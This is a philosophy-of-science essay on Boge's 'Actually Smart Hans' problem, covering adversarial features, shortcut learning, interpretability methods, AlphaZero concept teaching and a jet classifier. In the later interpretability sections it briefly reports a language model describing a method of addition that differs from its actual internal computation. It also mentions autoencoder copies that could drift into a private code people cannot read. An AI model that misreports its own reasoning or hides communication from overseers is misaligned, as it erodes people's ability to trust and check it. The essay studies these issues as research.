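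I think Freiesleben has a better argument for Boge's side. Even if something in the panda's texture does suggest a gibbon, the animal's shape should outweigh it, and the network doesn't give shape that priority. The network is therefore missing a connection between features, which is what Boge needs to show, and the argument doesn't depend on how small the change was.

### Fragile features that carry information

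Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are easy to fool because they rely on features that do predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse.

They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry the animal in it looks. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the correct class on average:

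E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. To find out whether the non-robust ones are worth anything by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
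2. Pick a new class for each photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for example, turn every cat into a dog.
3. Alter the photograph very slightly, so that the network puts it in the new class. It still looks like a cat to people.
4. Label it with the new class and train a second network on these pictures alone.
5. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

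The table shows how often the second network was right, with a normally trained network for comparison. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

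The last row is the most striking. If everything that looks like a cat has the label "dog", a network that learns from visible features will call ordinary cats dogs. The second network could only get ordinary photographs right by using what it learned from the faint alterations, so these must resemble something in real photographs of dogs. The last row also answers the objection that the alterations in the random-label experiment might have slightly strengthened visible features of the new class, because under the fixed rule the visible features point strongly to the wrong answer.

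Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected that the second network was merely absorbing what the first had learned from correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information to the second network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not as useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs.

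For Boge, the experiment weakens the comparison with the police officer, because a network that changes its answer when someone alters real evidence is not behaving like a person with dementia. It also suggests that networks can make good use of features that people do not perceive, the situation that worries him in science.

But Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections as the training data, so "useful" here means only useful for classifying photographs from those collections. The source tag on the horse pictures would have counted as useful too, since the classifier that relied on it had excellent test scores. The experiment shows that fragile features can be predictive throughout a data set, but Boge recognises that it leaves open whether any of these features correspond to hidden patterns worth knowing about.

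### What the Actually Smart Hans problem is

Boge states the problem as follows. Networks may develop proxies based on features that are

- non-obvious to humans, or even inscrutable;
- present across large and complex data sets;
- highly fruitful for scientific prediction and discovery.

Researchers would then lack the concepts they need to understand why the network succeeds and to build theoretical models of their own. This could happen even if the network has only proxies for concepts.

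Boge begins his argument that this could happen with the history of physics. Physicists arrived at strange concepts such as spin, colour charge and entanglement through a long exchange between evidence and theory. Networks develop proxies without relying on theory, and adversarial examples suggest that some of these proxies respond to features people cannot make out. A network might therefore develop a proxy that only a new and equally strange concept could match. Iten and colleagues hope that a successor to SciNet will suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics. Boge points out that they could interpret SciNet's units in the pendulum test only because they already knew which quantities to compare the units with.

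The first condition covers both features that are non-obvious because nobody has looked and features that stay obscure even after people know where to look. The source tags are of the first kind, since they had gone unnoticed for years but anyone can see them once somebody points them out. If the Actually Smart Hans problem were about features like that, it would usually end with a good explanation. It is a lasting problem only if the features are of the second kind, and Boge's "or even" leaves open how often he expects that.

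The contrast with Clever Hans then comes down to whether the feature generalises and whether people can recognise it:

| | People can recognise the feature | People cannot readily recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds widely** | Ordinary success, such as SciNet's use of damping | Actually Smart Hans |
| **It fails outside the data** | Clever Hans that people can spot, such as the source tag | Clever Hans that is hard to spot, such as the pixel-level detail in defect detection |

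The rows are less clear-cut than they look. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates shortcuts that come from how people collected the data, like the source tag, from shortcuts that exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. A classifier that looks at the background will do fairly well anywhere, but it still uses a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on what people want from the classifier, and they cannot decide whether they want it to use a feature they cannot identify.

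### How could anyone tell the two apart?

Scientists who see only a network's successes cannot tell which column or row they are in. The usual check for Clever Hans is to remove the suspicious feature and see whether performance drops, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Scientists can only do this if they already suspect a particular feature, and they may not if the feature is inscrutable. Even if they find the relevant pixels, they will not know whether the pattern in them is worth keeping.

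Buckner makes the task harder by adding artefacts to real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself does not change. Someone who didn't know about the Doppler effect would draw a false conclusion from this, but meteorologists who understand it use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching. An artefact can therefore be reliable, predictive and misleading at once. Buckner wants to divide predictive but inscrutable features into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. Many birds, for instance, have four types of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most people.

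Buckner suggests training networks of many different designs on the same data. If they all pick up the same feature, it is less likely to be a by-product of one design. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of this sort when they trained five designs on photographs altered using one original network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs, which suggests that different networks share fragile features.

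However, agreement between designs cannot rule out a flaw in the data, since five networks trained on the horse pictures might all learn to read the tag. To check for such a flaw, scientists need data from another source, such as a different hospital or particle detector. If the network still succeeds, it is much less likely to be relying on a shortcut from the original data collection. A failure is harder to interpret. Better resizing made the defect detector fail by removing fine detail unrelated to defects, but it would also have removed equally fine detail that was related to them.

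Buckner also sees more promise in these features than Boge does. Evolution shaped people's sense of which things are similar, and that sense may not capture everything a mature science could use. Networks can search more widely. If a feature no human can grasp allows better prediction and control, Buckner thinks science might have good reason to use it, provided researchers learn enough about where it comes from. Boge does not deny the benefit but objects to the loss of understanding, so the two could agree on every fact about a given network and still describe it differently.

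There may not yet be an Actually Smart Hans network. Boge calls the problem contingent but "entirely likely to happen", and his paper documents no confirmed case. The physics networks he discusses relied on quantities such as mass and damping, for which physicists already had concepts. The fragile features in photographs may well be inscrutable, but networks use them to sort animals that people can already tell apart, and nobody has made a scientific discovery with them.

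Protein folding comes closest to being an Actually Smart Hans case. Boge begins his paper with a 2020 remark by a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how sequence relates to structure. But AlphaFold could also succeed by combining thousands of familiar features in a way that is too complicated to follow, which would leave a gap in understanding without any missing concept. To confirm an Actually Smart Hans, someone would have to isolate a particular feature inside the network, show that predictions depend on it in independently collected data, and find that specialists still could not say what it was.

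## What the problem means for interpreting trained networks

Isolating such a feature requires interpretability methods, which are techniques for finding out what a trained network relies on or what its parts respond to. Most of these methods compare the network with something people already know, such as the pendulum constants that made SciNet's units readable. Boge thinks it far-fetched to expect new concepts to be as easy to read off. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) add that nobody learns anything new about the pendulum by plotting units against known constants.

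### Reading units against known quantities

Suppose SciNet had stored k + b in one unit and k − b in another, instead of the spring constant k and the damping constant b. Its predictions would be just as good, because half the sum of the two units is k and half the difference is b. A physicist who knows k and b would recognise the combinations from the plots, but someone who doesn't would have no reason in the activations to prefer one pair of quantities to the other. SciNet's training favoured statistically independent units, which narrows the choice, but a unit could still store k² in place of k.

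Some newer methods find features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a long list that it learns. People or a language model then name each direction by looking at the inputs where it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers judge a name by how well it predicts when the direction is active, so a name for something merely correlated with the feature can pass the test. A sparse autoencoder might well find a feature that nobody has conceived of, but the feature would probably be named after the most similar familiar one.

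Boge and Mosig discuss another way to avoid relying on labels, a method by Wetzel that searches for an equation expressing what a network has learned. Someone still has to choose which symbols may appear in the equation, and the search can only cover a limited set of equations. Boge accepts that interpretability methods may partly help, but doubts that they would be enough if reproducing a network's success required many complex new concepts at once, as a replacement for quantum physics might.

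### Would real concepts make the problem easier?

Boge argues that the problem is worse because networks have only proxies for concepts. A network with real concepts could also outsmart people, but it could probably explain its findings to them. A network with proxies lacks the semantic knowledge to do so, and its reasons would seem nonsensical even if they contained valuable information. Boge's example is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that could write out the steps behind an answer, though critics suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

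Language models have improved a great deal since then. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the experts found an error in their own solution and the model was right. Chandra and colleagues also note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

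The physics test graded only final answers, so it shows little about how well the model explains them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also graded the reasoning in *PHYRD*. Some of their problems require deriving a published result, and others require working out what follows if the theoretical conditions change. Across five models, accuracy on the second kind ranged from 18.6% to 74.4% without outside sources. Tools helped four of the models complete more of these problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

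These results count against Boge's expectation that a system without full concepts would produce nonsense when asked for reasons. They don't show that a model could teach people a new concept, because the problems in *TheoPhysEval* require known techniques. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which the other four agents also failed. The task was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. This is closer to what Boge has in mind, since the solver has to work back from data to an unknown law. But this is only one problem, and its solution depends partly on a play on the wording.

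### Explaining a subject and reporting on oneself

A model may explain physics well and still be unable to report which internal features it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. Combining the estimate of roughly 92 with the last digit, 5, gives 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add without any such guide.

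Researchers have since tried to get the report from the activations themselves. In a natural language autoencoder, one modified copy of a language model turns an activation pattern into an English description, and a second modified copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

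Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a pattern and still be wrong about what the pattern does. They imagine a pattern described as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and reflecting the model's decision to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the part about the words. If so, replacing the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

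Researchers can sometimes check a description independently. In one case, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and altered the model's activations to match. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim that the activation pattern affects the rhyme, but not every claim a description might make about the pattern.

The method has a further drawback for features that nobody has conceived. Its designers start the training with summaries in ordinary English and penalise descriptions that move too far from that style, because the two copies could otherwise develop a private code that people can't read. But the penalty also forces the first copy to describe even these features in familiar words.

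All this seems to support Boge, but people are often no better at explaining their own decisions. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld cite, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. They certainly had concepts of faces and beauty, so having concepts doesn't guarantee that one can say what a decision was based on. A network with real concepts might leave researchers just as puzzled.

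Many scientific networks produce no language. AlphaFold2 returns a protein structure, and a particle classifier returns a score, so researchers have to work out for themselves what they can learn from these networks.

### Three paths to understanding

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, describes three ways in which scientists might do this:

- **Uncover the network's method.** Scientists use interpretability methods to find out how the network makes its predictions, and then approach the phenomenon in the same way themselves.
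- **Match its predictions with an explanatory model.** They find out which variables matter to the network and build a separate model from these, one that they understand.
- **Learn from its outputs directly.** They study the predictions without looking inside the network.

Boge thinks learning from a network's outputs alone usually gives much weaker understanding than a suitable explanation would. The most developed example of matching a network's predictions comes from particle physics.

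### Translating a jet classifier

When a fast-moving W boson decays into two quarks, a detector records a single spray of particles, called a jet, with two clusters of energy inside it. A jet from a single quark or gluon usually has one cluster. Physicists had six standard quantities for telling the two kinds of jet apart, including the jet's mass. A convolutional network given only a 32-by-32-pixel image of the jet did slightly better than all six combined.

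Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, wanted to know what the network had found that physicists had missed. They assembled 7,545 candidate quantities, all built from the energies and angles of the particles in a jet, and searched them as follows:

1. Form pairs of one W jet and one ordinary jet. Keep only the pairs that the network and the six-quantity classifier rank in opposite orders.
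2. Find the candidate that most often ranks these pairs the way the network does.
3. Add this candidate to the six quantities and train a small new classifier on all seven.

The winning candidate was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

The sum runs over all choices of four pixels a, b, c and d. Each z is that pixel's share of the jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam, and each θ is the angular distance between two pixels. Squaring the shares gives energetic particles more weight. If a, b and c are not all different, one of the distances is zero, which makes the whole term zero. The quantity is therefore nonzero only for jets with energy in at least three pixels. According to Faucett and colleagues, physicists had not considered it before.

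The table compares the classifiers. "Agreement" is the share of pairs that a classifier ranks in the same order as the network.

| Classifier | AUC | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard quantities | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six plus the new one | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| 488 quantities | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9531 | 1 |

The new quantity closes almost the whole gap in accuracy, but agreement with the network stays at 0.971. We would expect agreement to rise if the network had been using this quantity. Faucett and colleagues conclude that the network uses information that their seven quantities don't capture. Many other candidates did about as well in the search, including a simple count of the particles in the jet. Physicists therefore gained a useful quantity that they can study and calibrate, but they can't be sure the network learned it.

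People also had to supply the candidates for the search, and Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate that step. If none of the candidates had worked, the network's strategy might have been missing from the list, or it might have been a complicated combination of quantities on it. An Actually Smart Hans would produce the same failure, and the search could not have distinguished between these explanations.

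Boge adds that such successes rely on well-understood benchmark data, and that the same task might be much harder with new and poorly understood data. Here, physicists had simulated all five million events, knew which kind of jet each contained, and already had a theory of what makes the two kinds differ.

### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may also learn a network's concept without having a name or formula for it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack.

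Without using human labels, the researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that correspond to plans, meaning sequences of moves with a common purpose. To check that a concept was new, they kept only directions containing information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. They also filtered for teachable concepts by testing whether another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

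For each remaining concept, they chose chess positions that illustrate it and showed four leading grandmasters the positions along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. After studying the examples, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

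The grandmasters' success in learning from AlphaZero is the best evidence so far that people can sometimes overcome the problem. It also counts against the strong form of Boge's claim about proxies, because AlphaZero has no language and still provided what the grandmasters needed. They learned from well-chosen examples, much as people learn to recognise a style of painting.

But the study filtered out any concept that another system could not learn, so it shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable but doesn't measure how much. It also had only four players and compared their performance before and after the teaching, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

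The new concepts were also fairly close to existing ones. Schut and colleagues report that they often combine familiar chess ideas, though in ways that go against traditional principles. A grandmaster already knows what a queen is and why regrouping might help, whereas the physicists who arrived at entanglement had no such familiar parts to combine. It is also much easier to check whether a chess move is good than whether a new scientific concept is.

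### Can scientists understand a phenomenon through an opaque model?

Some philosophers doubt that scientists need to look inside a network at all. Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. What scientists can learn about cities from this model depends on evidence that real people choose their homes in a similar way, not on how a programmer implements the model.

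Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. Scientists might learn a good deal about a subject as a whole from a network's outputs, such as which protein shapes exist and how they are related. Philosophers call this objectual understanding. Explanatory understanding means knowing why something is the case, such as why a protein folds as it does. Räz and Beisbart think this requires understanding the network.

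Boge and Mosig mostly agree with Räz and Beisbart. AlphaFold2 is closely connected to a lot of good evidence about proteins, but it does not provide a mechanism of folding. Boge and Mosig disagree with Räz and Beisbart about how much of the network scientists need to understand, because they think knowing which features it uses may be enough. Data planing, for example, showed that a network relied on a particle's mass without showing how the network computed it.

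An Actually Smart Hans would be a difficult case for Sullivan. By definition, its features hold widely, so scientists could have excellent evidence that its predictions are reliable without understanding the phenomenon. Sullivan could answer that reliable predictions are the wrong kind of evidence. The evidence for Schelling's model concerns how people choose their homes, a process the model describes. But to collect that kind of evidence for a network, scientists would first have to know what process its features reflect, which is itself a problem of interpretability.

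Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, turns this reply into a more general argument. To understand why something happened, scientists need an explanation that is largely correct, and they must accept it with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it. Beisbart asks whether a network that predicts tomorrow's weather provides one, and reconstructs its prediction as an argument:

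1. Today, the measured quantities X have the values x.
2. Tomorrow's quantities Y depend on X according to the function f that the network computes.
3. So tomorrow Y will have the values f(x).

The argument may be sound, but its second step contains no recognisable law, cause or mechanism. The function f might break down into statements of these, but scientists who only know how to train and run the network cannot tell whether it does. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and also explain many other things.

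A study by Lemos and colleagues seems to be a counterexample. They trained a network on the orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and given it connections that represented forces between pairs of bodies.

Beisbart's argument applies even if no concept is missing, so failing to understand a successful network is not enough to show that it is an Actually Smart Hans.

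### Putting explanations to the test

An explanation suggested by an interpretability method may be wrong. Boge and Mosig compare the danger to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an ingenious author can invent a use for almost any trait. They demand that interpretability-based explanations yield predictions that researchers can test with new kinds of evidence, not only with the network's own training and test data.

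Suppose a method highlights certain regions in images of tumours as important to a network's diagnosis. One hypothesis, H, might be that the network responds to inflamed tissue, and a rival hypothesis that it responds to marks left by the scanner. Both fit the highlighted regions. Examining tissue samples from these regions could separate them, because only H predicts inflammation there. Boge and Mosig adopt a measure from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach for how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E:

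power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H if E is true, given everything already known. Explanatory power ranges from −1 to 1. If finding inflammation would make H 90% probable and not finding it would leave H at 10%, the power is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. In a good test, H has high power to explain the result and its rival has high power to explain the opposite result.

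Such tests can show that researchers have mistranslated what a network has learned, for example by giving a familiar name to an unfamiliar feature. But researchers need a hypothesis to test, and both hypotheses about the tumours use concepts that doctors already have.

Boge and Mosig's historical example suggests how a missing concept might still emerge. The British navy gave its sailors lemons against scurvy from 1797, but nobody knew why lemons worked. The remedy sometimes failed, such as when people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes instead. These failures showed that some citrus juices didn't work, which gave researchers a reason to look for a substance those juices had lost. The failures remained unexplained for more than a century, until chemists identified vitamin C. Researchers can produce failures in a network far more quickly, by changing its inputs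 or switching off its units, and a pattern in those failures could point to a feature before anyone has a concept for it.
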